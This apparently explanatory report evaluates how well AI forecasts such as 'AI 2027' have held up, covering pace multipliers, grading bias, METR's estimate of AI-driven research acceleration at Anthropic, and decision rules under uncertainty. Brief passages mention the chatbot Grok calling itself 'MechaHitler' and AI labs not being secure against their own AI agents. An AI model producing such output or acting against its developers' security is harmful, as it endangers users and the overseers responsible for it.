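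Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's findings that AI was making progress at the company 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4% even under the team's most aggressive model, Kokotajlo's. All the team's forecasters now thought that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. The faster progress is a real example of the bold claim in the table because it was so unlikely on the team's earlier view.

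The observation didn't change everyone's forecast equally. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that he had changed his only slightly, since he already expected something like it. This fits the rule, because the same observation has a smaller ratio for someone whose view had made it likely.

METR's result is also an estimate, so the rule has to allow for error. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* noted that Anthropic redacted parts of the report and that METR's own staff disagreed about some of it. Suppose the 60% and 6% from the bold claim are the chances of a real doubling of speed, and that METR would always report a real doubling but would also have a 10% chance of reporting one if none had happened. The chance of such a report is then 64% if the hypothesis is right and about 15% if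 it's wrong. The ratio falls from 10 to about 4, and the reader ends at 18% instead of 34%. The drop is this large because, if the hypothesis is wrong, a false alarm is more likely than a real doubling.

### How a good score can mislead

The five ordinary hits raised the reader's probability to 22% only because they were independent. If investors pour money into AI, companies buy more chips, build more data centres and train larger models. A forecaster who predicted all three may have been right only about the investment. If five claims always come true or fail together, five hits give no more evidence than one, and the reader should be at 6.9%.

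In the first grading of *AI 2027*, 7 of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power. To keep computing power from dominating the result, the AI Futures Project averaged within each category before combining the categories. This correction made the scenario look slower, which is some reason to trust the grading.

Vague wording also makes a hit weaker evidence, because the claim can pass whichever hypothesis is right. The scenario says that by late 2025 companies "frequently" update their models. The team counted this as correct because several OpenAI releases were probably continuations of one base model. A commenter who had pictured daily or weekly retraining gave it a B or B−.

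Numbers don't always make a claim easy to grade. The team once summarised the scenario as putting the leading company's valuation at $2.5 trillion "by 2026", and a commenter on Second Thoughts took this to mean the end of the year. In the story, the figure is about $1 trillion in April 2026 and $3 trillion in December. Even the April figure was hard to grade, because OpenAI's official valuation was $852 billion, but trading in private companies' shares had put it a little above $1 trillion. Whether the claim was right depended on which valuation the grader used.

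Authors who grade themselves have to settle many cases like this, and even honest ones can settle them generously. If an author counts half of all misses as hits, the ordinary claim passes 85% of the time when the hypothesis is right and 75% when it's wrong. Five "hits" then raise the hypothesis's probability from 5% to only 9%, compared with 22% under strict grading.

Sometimes the author also has to decide what the prediction was. By early 2026, METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the team's timelines model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the team's published graph, which contained an error. The model may be the fairer test of the team's thinking, but the graph was what most readers saw, and they can reasonably grade that.

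Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead graded the scenario again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), leaving out older predictions, including the mid-2025 ones about test scores. That makes sense for measuring current speed, but it removed the SWE-bench miss. Their largest error was on public interest in AI, and they wondered whether they had chosen a bad measure of it. They may well have, though authors are more likely to question a measure when their prediction missed.

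The remaining problem is that forecasters get attention because they turned out to be right. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander recommended the new scenario partly because Kokotajlo's 2021 post had held up so well. If 100 people each publish five claims and have an even chance on every one, each person has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, but there is a 96% chance that at least one person will. A reader who hears only about that person learns almost nothing about their forecasting skill. Dai pointed out that a single forecaster can produce the same effect by making many predictions and later arguing that the correct ones were the most important.

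This counts less against Kokotajlo than against a lucky stock-picker, because hardly anyone else wrote a year-by-year history of AI in 2021. *AI 2027* is also a better test than the 2021 post, since people were already watching him when it came out and didn't pick it out later for its success. Scoring everyone on the same period would be better still. Todd did this over 18 months for superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He reported that his own forecasts had been too slow.

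### Measuring the pace instead

The AI Futures Project uses its grades mainly to estimate how fast its scenario is unfolding. It writes a detailed trajectory and later checks whether events are roughly on track. If they are, it estimates a pace multiplier, which is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario, and adjusts the remaining dates to match.

For example, a leading company in the story is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two or three months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication. Dividing the story's time by the real time gives a little under half the story's pace, and the team's figure was 44%.

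Across all the categories, the team's estimate in early 2026 was about 65%. In the story, takeoff begins 21 months after April 2025, in January 2027, and ends after 33 months, at the close of that year. The new dates come from dividing by the pace:

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, or December 2027

33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, or July 2029

The same sum for other paces gives:

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
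|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | July 2029 |
| 58% | April 2028 | January 2030 |

The 58% and the 84% come from the same grades. Averaging by category gives 58%, while taking the median of the individual predictions gives 84%, and this choice of method alone moves the start of takeoff by 11 months. The August regrade, which used different predictions, gave between 70% and 90%.

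The calculation assumes that one multiplier fits every stage. A trip might consist of a half-hour walk to a station and an hour on a train. If you walk at 65% of your planned speed, the method predicts that the whole trip will take 138 minutes. But walking slowly doesn't slow the train, so the trip will take 106 minutes if a train is waiting. If you miss the train, the trip may take much longer than either estimate.

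Takeoff could differ from the earlier stages in a similar way, because AI would be doing more and more of the research. The team made one correction for this problem. It added an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff to its model, which moved the predicted takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The pace can also change within a stage. If progress ran at 65% of the story's speed for the first year and then doubled to 130%, takeoff would begin after about 22 months, in February 2027, instead of 32. METR's November finding gives this worry some empirical support. In August, the team graded the speedup of AI research as well behind most other measures. By November, the team thought AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario.

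Part of the low grade had come from a change in the starting point. Suppose a scenario has AI making research 1.10 times as fast at the start and 1.30 times as fast at the end, and the forecaster later decides that the real figures were 1.00 and 1.14. Measured from the original starting point, progress is 0.04 out of 0.20, a pace of 20%. But the real rise was 0.14, which is 70% of the predicted rise. Something like this happened in the February grading. Second Thoughts took the resulting score of 17% as a sign that the most important part of the forecast was far behind. Kokotajlo replied that the speedup had grown at about the expected rate but from a lower starting point.

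More fundamentally, the method estimates only when the story will happen, on the assumption that it will. The team does check whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but its four steps include no threshold for deciding that they are. At a pace of 20%, the method would still predict takeoff, beginning in January 2034. Dai's worry is justified here, because a miss that should count against the story can instead just lower the pace multiplier.

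Kokotajlo gave the method little weight in his own forecast. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the method moved his date for an automated coder by one month. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. His median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, although all three had seen the same grades.

### A story or a list?

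Forecasters can produce dated claims without writing a story. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Each prediction has a named event, a threshold and a deadline. Nobody edits the wording afterwards, and the next edition grades the predictions. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses.

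Ten one-sentence predictions take far less work than a scenario, and they are easier to score because nobody has to decide which sentences were predictions and which were background detail. Self-grading is still a problem. The report's score on its own 2025 predictions was 20% if only full hits count and 45% if partial hits count as half. The report includes a reason for every verdict and a warning to be suspicious of the partial ones.

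We can learn little from a list's hit rate unless we also know how difficult its claims were. As the report notes, predicting that nothing unusual will happen would score well but give readers no information.

Most of the report's misses were in timing. In 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Such a claim is counted as wrong under a one-year deadline, though it would be counted as slow under the pace method. Grading it as a miss is right for someone who had to act in 2019, but it discards information useful for understanding where events were going.

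A list of separate predictions also doesn't show how they depend on each other. *AI 2027* does, so if AI fails to speed up research in 2026, readers can see which later events depended on that speedup. And a list of predictions for next year can test a claim about takeoff only if someone has worked out what should happen before a takeoff.

The best use of a scenario may be to have its writers list the twenty claims that matter most to its conclusion and ask people who doubt the scenario to put a probability on each. That would take days rather than months, and would supply the number usually missing from the likelihood ratio, the chance that a claim comes true even if the scenario is wrong.

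### Writing a claim that others can grade

"AI will have transformed programming by the end of 2026" is impossible to grade. A usable version would be "By 31 December 2026, METR will have published an 80% time horizon of at least 120 working hours for an AI system." It has an event, a threshold, a deadline and a source for the number. The writer should also say whether unreleased systems count and which version of METR's tests applies, because METR revised them in early 2026. The claim also needs a fallback, since the team expected time horizons to become harder to measure as AI improves.

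The threshold for testing a dated claim should fall where the rival views disagree. On the path that matches *AI 2027*, the team's original model gave an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, and its newer model gave about a year. An actual result of two months would be well ahead of the original model's forecast but far behind the newer model's, so someone has to choose the test before the result is known.

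Readers sometimes have to make a forecaster's claim testable themselves. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, then tried to define "powerful AI" precisely enough that events could prove the prediction true or false. It also said it would have been better if Anthropic had predicted what should happen along the way. Without intermediate claims, nobody can test the forecast until its final deadline.

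A reader can also prepare by writing down, before the result arrives, the chance of a hit if the hypothesis is right, the chance if it's wrong, and what she will believe in each case. For the bold claim, she would write "5% now, 34% after a hit, 2% after a miss". If she can't imagine believing 34%, then either her 6% chance of a hit if the hypothesis is wrong was probably too low or her starting 5% was too high, and it's better to find that out before she knows the result. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades another well-known AI forecast, similarly lists the conditions under which its author would change the grades.

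Writing down expectations makes it possible to learn from the ones that fail. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers the estimated chance of early automation because the unusually fast progress its author had thought quite plausible for 2025 didn't appear. A later Redwood post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, reports an error in the other direction. Its author had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it was about twenty times as long.

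Dated claims also show when a forecaster has changed the requirements for a milestone. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that METR's time horizons were growing faster than he had thought. Another was that a new model had impressed him, and he had cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. He was open about the cut, and it may have been right. But the first reason concerns how fast AI is improving, and the second concerns how much improvement is needed. If a forecaster publishes the date under the old requirement next to the new one, readers can see how much of the shift came from each.

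## How have the dated claims in AI scenarios turned out?

*What 2026 looks like* is the best scenario to start with, because Kokotajlo published it in August 2021 and its last year is almost over. Most of its main events have happened, though some came years away from their date in the story:

| Claim | Date in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots become popular | 2022 | ChatGPT came out in November 2022 |
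| Excitement about AI peaks | 2023 | It rose sharply in 2023, but revenue and investment have kept growing since |
| America and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs | 2024 | America imposed broad export controls in October 2022 |
| AI plays Diplomacy at expert level | 2025 | Meta's Cicero finished in the top 10% of players in an online league in 2022 |
| Useful assistants arrive, and hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots | 2026 | By OpenAI's own count, ChatGPT had that many weekly users by 2025 |

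The export controls came two years earlier than in Kokotajlo's story, and the Diplomacy milestone came three years earlier, even though he has a reputation for expecting things too soon.

His clearest miss was the story's prediction that AI would make propaganda far more effective. He has since acknowledged that AI propaganda hasn't been as effective as feared. The blog Second Thoughts counted this remark against *AI 2027*, and he replied that he had meant the 2021 story.

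Reviewers have still been impressed. Asterisk's interviewer called the predictions "frighteningly accurate". Scott Alexander, who was by then Kokotajlo's co-author, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the publication date could mistake the post for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history.

How much credit the post deserves depends on what other people expected in 2021, and nobody seems to have surveyed forecasters on the same claims then. The State of AI Report had predicted a fight over chips three years earlier, so the post wasn't unusual in predicting one. Ajeya Cotra, another AI forecaster, had published a model in 2020 that was about right on spending and the price of computing. But she assumed algorithms would improve by roughly 30% a year, and Alexander later put the real figure at about 200%. Kokotajlo suspected that many readers who thought advanced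 AI was decades away had found his story roughly right.

People who followed AI closely probably gave the general direction of the story a decent chance, so its success is only modest evidence for them. It's much stronger evidence against the view that language models would remain a curiosity. It isn't evidence about takeover, because Kokotajlo left that chapter out.

### How *AI 2027* did in 2025

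In February 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that progress on its numerical predictions was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. The individual results varied widely:

| Claim for 2025 | Result | Pace, where 1 is on schedule |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| 80% time horizon for coding | Measured by METR | 1.04 against the team's model, 0.66 against its published graph |
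| Annualised revenue of $18 billion at the leading company | About $20 billion at OpenAI | Slightly ahead |
| A valuation of $500 billion in June | OpenAI reached it in October | 0.44 |
| Speed-up of AI research | Estimated, since nobody can observe it directly | 0.17 |
| Growth in computing power | Partly estimated | Mostly on schedule |

The 65% figure comes from averaging by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them are about computing power, where the scenario did well, and those seven then count for more.

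Suppose all seven computing predictions were at 100%, and the other eight, spread over four categories, were all at 53%. The mean of the 15 predictions would be 75%, but the mean of the five category averages would be only 62%. The median can rise even more. It is the eighth-highest of the 15 results, so if the seven computing results are the highest, the median is the best of the other eight, however low the rest are.

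The team had a good reason for preferring to average by category: it was much less sure how capable AI would become with a given amount of computing power than how much computing power there would be. Even the computing results are partly uncertain, because companies don't publish the size of their training runs. The team's best guess was that nobody had trained a substantially larger model in 2025 than GPT-4.5, which came out that February.

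The SWE-bench result looks worse or better depending on the starting score. The team started from 72%, so AI gained 2.5 of the predicted 13 points. In *tdko's shortform*, the LessWrong user tdko put the best score at the scenario's launch at about 64%, which means AI gained half of the predicted 21 points.

In August 2025, the same user, tdko, noticed that GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, while the team's graph showed four hours by the end of the year. To match the graph, the time horizon would have had to grow almost tenfold in five months. tdko called this strong evidence against the accelerating curve, and was right about the curve on the graph, which the team had drawn incorrectly.

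The research speed-up got the lowest grade, 0.17, but it's also the hardest to measure, so the grade comes from comparing one guess with another. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Anthropic later surveyed its technical staff, whose median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. Even if they were right, research as a whole would have sped up by much less, because experiments still need computing time. In a comment, AI Futures Project explained that METR's trial hadn't come out when the team wrote *AI 2027*, so the team had started from too high an estimate.

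The team thought most of the claims without numbers were on schedule. In the scenario, AI agents in mid-2025 could order a burrito, but few people used them. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent that July and demonstrated it booking a trip, and it struggled to attract users. Some of the other claims were weak tests. For example, the team admitted that its account of how companies train models to follow a written specification was already true when it published the scenario.

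It also found a substantial error. In the story, the leading American company is three to nine months ahead of its domestic rivals, but the team put the real lead at zero to two months. The difference matters to the plot because a company with almost no lead has less room to slow down on its own. The scenario also said that AI systems in public use would no longer misbehave as badly as in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", though users had partly provoked it and the team wasn't sure whether to count the incident.

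### What other forecasters expected

The AI Digest survey asked 421 people for forecasts of 2025, and three of its questions overlap with the scenario. The results below come from Epoch AI's analysis, the team's grading and *Checking in on AI-2027*:

| | *AI 2027* | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 88% by the end of the year | 74.5% in mid-2025, 80.9% at the end of the year |
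| OSWorld, a test of simple computer use | 65% in August | 60% by the end of the year | 62% in late September, 72.6% by the end of the year |
| Annualised revenue | $18 billion at the leading company | $16 billion at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | About $20 billion at OpenAI, $30.4 billion at all three |

The scenario was more accurate than the survey on computer use and revenue, and both were too optimistic about SWE-bench. The computer-use comparison is slightly inexact because the September OSWorld score comes from a revised version of the test, which *Checking in on AI-2027* judged about as hard as the original.

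The revenue result is the most striking. Part of the survey's error came from its question, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculated that the three companies' revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion.

On the other tests, the median forecaster was almost exactly right about open-ended machine learning problems and very hard mathematics, but predicted 62% on cybersecurity tasks when the result was 82%. Forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advance as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. *AI 2027* also overestimated public interest in AI.

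The survey isn't a good record of what sceptics thought. Half of the forecasters expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. People less interested in AI might have forecast the revenue even less accurately.

Within the survey, people who expected such machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later, so test scores in 2025 did little to settle who was right about the longer term. Epoch AI suggested this is because someone can expect late dates either because they think progress on tests will be slow, or because they expect fast progress on tests but think it is weak evidence of progress on real work. Higher test scores don't count against the second view.

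### A year of revisions

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* changed their minds in both directions. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the original timelines and gave the latest dates, published a retrospective after a year. Its median for AI that could outperform a company's best engineers had been 2032. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had moved much closer to that date, and caution seemed to be winning. Then they moved back:

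| | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder | Lifland's median | Pace compared with *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | About 65% |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount | Not regraded |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | 70–90% |

Outside the team, Second Thoughts argued that the 65% mostly reflected test scores and data-centre construction, and gave more weight to the low grade for research speed-up. Two team members replied, but they described that grade differently. Kokotajlo explained why it was as low as 17%, while Lifland said the pace was 17% slower than predicted, which would make the grade 83%.

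They made a better point about revenue, which was slightly ahead of the scenario in the February grading and had since moved further ahead. Kokotajlo considered revenue closely related to what AI can do in the real world. The blogger answered that revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology but still low for systems with such good test scores, since companies should have been paying far more for AI that could do everything those scores implied. Both points are fair, and the second explains why strong revenue hasn't persuaded people who expect AI to be hard to use.

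A LessWrong post, *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, tried to cover the whole scenario. In April 2026 it sorted 53 predictions and rated 27 of them (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track, though only 14 (26%) were confirmed. It rated another 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable, and leaving out those 22 raises the success rate from 51% to 87%. The same table can therefore be used to report a success rate as low as 26% or as high as 87%, depending on how the predictions are counted.

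*Situational Awareness* has a mixed record too. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* found that three of the essay's eight major predictions were on track and one, that open models would fade, was clearly wrong. The other four were undecided or too early to grade.

### The claims for 2026

*AI 2027* predicted that at the end of 2026 the leading company would have annualised revenue of $55 billion and be worth about $2.5 trillion, and that AI would be making its research 1.9 times as fast. A central path from the team's timelines model projected an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks at that date.

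The revenue claim has probably come true early. In the spring of 2026, the Second Thoughts blogger put OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue at around $60 billion. By the end of September, Reuters had reported more than $65 billion for Anthropic alone, and Axios nearly $70 billion for OpenAI, both citing unnamed sources. Annualised revenue is a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year, so a fast-growing company can report far more than it has earned in any one year.

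The valuation will probably fall short of the prediction. Bloomberg reported in September that OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, a little over half the predicted figure. In the spring, one reader told Lifland that he expected about $2 trillion by the end of December, and Lifland thought that reasonable. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which would give it a public market price.

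The time-horizon claim may be impossible to grade. Three working weeks is 120 hours, but in early 2026 METR's tests included only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that in February Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. With so few long tasks, the tests can't show whether a system's 80% time horizon is 60 hours or 120.

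The answer also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research found much longer time horizons on software tasks that are easy to check, but horizons two or three times shorter than METR's on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies. A system could pass the three-week mark on easily checked tasks and still fall far short of it on the randomly picked ones.

The political claims have done worse. The chapter "China Wakes Up" has the Chinese government bring the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and give them far more computing power. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concluded that this apparently hadn't happened, though the team noted that it has no experts on China. The team was more satisfied with the claim that Chinese models would be about six months behind. One index of test scores put the gap at four months, and the team suspected that the real gap was larger. It also thought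 the story's figure of 12% for China's share of computing power was still reasonable, but it had no good measurement of that share.

In the scenario, the leading company was also safe from criminal gangs and disloyal employees by this point. The team judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic fit that description, because they weren't secure against their own AI agents, although they might be better at preventing model theft.

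*AI 2027* also left out an important political event. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly asked all the leading companies to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. In the story, the leading company's doubts become public only a year later, when someone leaks a memo in October 2027. The core claim that the people in charge press on could still prove right, because a public appeal doesn't mean the companies will slow down.

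### Has AI made research 1.9 times as fast?

The best evidence on the research speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing researchers and studying internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. They estimated that those scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

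This 1.9 and the scenario's 1.9 measure different things, so the match doesn't show that the forecast was exactly right. The scenario's figure covers only progress on algorithms, while METR's covers all progress in what the models can do, whatever caused it.

To compare the two speedups, we can use the scenario's assumption that algorithms account for about half of AI progress. Making that half 1.9 times as fast speeds up overall progress by a factor of 0.5 × 1.9 + 0.5, or 1.45. For Anthropic, METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used in their November revision. Since 1.7 is more than 1.45, the claim seems to have come true at Anthropic before its deadline.

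Lifland and colleagues put Anthropic's lead over the scenario at five months, but the estimate depends on how you convert the multiplier into the overall speed of progress. The half-and-half rule gives a smaller lead. In the story, the multiplier rises from 1.9 at the end of 2026 to 3 in January 2027, which would raise the overall speed from 1.45 to 2. The story would therefore pass 1.7 around the turn of the year, putting Anthropic two or three months ahead.

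The scenario's claim may also not have come true yet. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR would not be surprised by a true acceleration anywhere between 1.3 and 3. If it is 1.3 and AI caused 80% of it, AI has sped up progress by a factor of only 1.24, which is too little for the claim to be true. At that 80% share, the claim requires an acceleration of at least about 1.56, just above the bottom of that range.

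METR gave other reasons for caution. Its index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. On the other hand, the index could understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary, adds that METR found only a 1.4-fold acceleration when it included models from every developer. That could mean that Anthropic's older scores were too low, or that the company tunes its models less to tests than its rivals do.

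Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the details would show other companies how to go faster. His reason is plausible, but Anthropic is about to sell shares, so it also has commercial reasons to keep such details private.

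Anthropic's own statements are weaker evidence. In informal polls, its employees estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence because people answered quickly and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In its filing for the share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but hadn't taken part in the assessment or seen the removed evidence.

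Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept to its old pace. The acceleration became clear when METR added unreleased models. The early chapters of *AI 2027* depict a company that keeps its best systems for internal use, so any public grading of the scenario will probably lag behind actual progress.

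### The sceptics' record

Sceptics should face the same standard, but few of them have made claims that anyone can grade yet. Taylor Lunt's list is the best exception, and his deadline is the end of 2027. His main prediction, that AI won't have automated AI research by then, has held so far. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still serves mostly as an assistant in research. McCandlish says METR also concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

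Lunt's reasoning has held up less well than his prediction. He thought language models couldn't make the unexpected connections that research needs. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at "research taste". This is roughly the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. The tasks all had checkable answers, and the results weren't yet public, so this is only early evidence. Lunt also predicted that no committee with the power to pause AI would have debated doing so. After the September appeal, whether he was right may depend on whether a company's own board counts as such a committee.

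Gary Marcus's critique of *AI 2027* is harder to grade. He doubted that AI would soon be reliable and recalled that in 2023 people had promised an end to made-up answers within months. He was right that this hadn't happened by 2025. But the scenario also described the agents of 2025 as unreliable, and the team's only reservation in its grading was that coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than it expected. Marcus and the team agreed about 2025, so that year's results don't show whose forecast was better. His calculation about the eight lottery tickets covered the whole scenario, so no event in 2025 or 2026 could have contradicted it.

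People with views between Marcus's and the team's have mostly been too cautious about 2026. In August, Cotra checked her ten predictions for the year in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She judged that one had already proved wrong, her prediction that AI would not play a video game such as Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 had finished one Pokémon game in May after months of play, and a newer Claude model finished another in June in about 50 hours. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Kokotajlo was also too cautious, since METR's estimate was well above what he had considered likely in August based on his own model.

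The research speed-up is therefore the result that best separates the rival views. It is evidence against the view that AI would help with coding but leave the pace of research almost unchanged. High revenue is evidence against the view that AI would not earn much money, but it is compatible with slow research.

The results so far do little to refute sceptics who always expected AI to keep improving on well-defined tasks but doubted that this would carry over to messy, real work. METR's index measures well-defined tasks, so it can't show that they are wrong. Redwood Research's comparison gives more reason to doubt them. If the improvement weren't carrying over, the gap between METR's tests and tasks from inside AI companies should be widening quickly, but it's a factor of two or three and doesn't seem to be growing fast.

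The end of 2027 will provide a much clearer test. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all office work will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. Lunt expects no such AI by the end of 2027.

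## When should an improbable scenario still shape plans?

By the end of 2027 it will be clear whether Lunt or Lifland's team was closer. Anyone who has to draft a law, hire staff or choose a career before then must act without knowing, but they can prepare for something like *AI 2027* without believing it. Similarly, a family that doesn't expect a fire still buys insurance, because a fire would be ruinous and the premium is small.

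An improbable detail in a scenario is a reason against a plan only if the plan depends on that detail. In *AI 2027*, for example, spies steal an AI model called Agent-2 in February 2027. A plan to guard models only in that month would depend on the date, but a company that permanently improves its security is preparing for theft by anyone at any time, which is far more probable.

### Probability, stakes and influence

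A rough way to value a precaution is to multiply three numbers:

expected benefit = chance of the danger × harm it would do × share of that harm the precaution prevents

The sceptical reader of *AI 2027* gave its three core claims a 4.8% chance. For her, a precaution is worth paying for if it would prevent harm worth at least 21 times its cost in the futures where those claims are true. For the more worried reader, who gave them 34%, the threshold is only about three times the cost. Although the two disagree about how dangerous AI is, both should support a precaution that would prevent harm worth fifty times its cost in those futures.

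The third number is easy to forget. The first hardware for verifying an AI treaty would cost up to ten billion dollars, so for the sceptical reader it has to prevent about $210 billion of harm. But the hardware does little unless governments sign a treaty, and the AI Futures Project puts the chance of something like Plan A at between 5% and 20%. At 5%, the treaty would have to prevent about $4.2 trillion of harm, 20 times as much. The hardware may still be a good bet against a danger that could kill most people.

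### When the stakes are too large

The same multiplication can justify almost anything if the harm is large enough. Suppose a stranger asks you for $10 and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. You think there's a one-in-a-billion chance that he can. The expected loss from refusing is a thousand lives, so you should apparently pay. If you still refuse, he can threaten a thousand trillion people instead.

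Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is reason enough to live as if God exists. Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution. Some would ignore probabilities below a threshold, but then a person could dismiss any large risk by splitting it into enough small ones. Others would limit how much any outcome can count, which would mean that beyond some point extra deaths hardly matter.

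The mugger's argument is suspicious because he chooses the stake himself and nobody can tell a chance of one in a billion from one in a trillion. The sceptical reader's 4.8% is rough too, but if the right figure is 2% or 10%, her answer changes only by a factor of about two. People routinely take precautions against much less likely dangers. An argument about AI comes closer to a mugging when someone concedes that the danger is almost impossible but appeals to the trillions of people who might live in the future.

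One check is to count only people alive today. A measure that lowered the risk of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 of them on average, so it would seem worthwhile. But hardly anyone could show that a measure lowers the risk by that little rather than not at all, or that it doesn't slightly increase the risk.

### Two plans and a mixture

For ordinary probabilities, the harder problem is that a plan for early AI can be the wrong plan for late AI. Take the organisation that had to choose between an emergency plan and a patient plan. It could also split its effort, for example by drafting emergency rules while it trains people for careers in government:

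| | AI comes soon | AI comes late | Expected payoff if "soon" has a 20% chance | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Patient plan | 2 | 5 | 4.4 | 8 |
| Mixed plan | 7 | 4 | 4.6 | 3 |

Regret is the difference between what a plan achieves and what the best available plan would have achieved in the same future. If AI comes soon, the best plan achieves 10 and the patient plan achieves 2, so the patient plan's regret is 8. If AI comes late, the emergency plan's regret is 5. The mixed plan's regret is 3 if AI comes soon and 1 if it comes late.

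Someone who wants to minimise the largest regret will choose the mixed plan, without needing to know how likely early AI is. This rule is useful when people can't agree on a probability. But it would still favour the mixed plan if early AI had a one in a thousand chance, even though the patient plan's expected payoff would then be almost 5 and the mixed plan's about 4. Because the rule gives an absurd future as much weight as a likely one, planners have to leave absurd futures out of the table, which requires at least a rough idea of what is probable.

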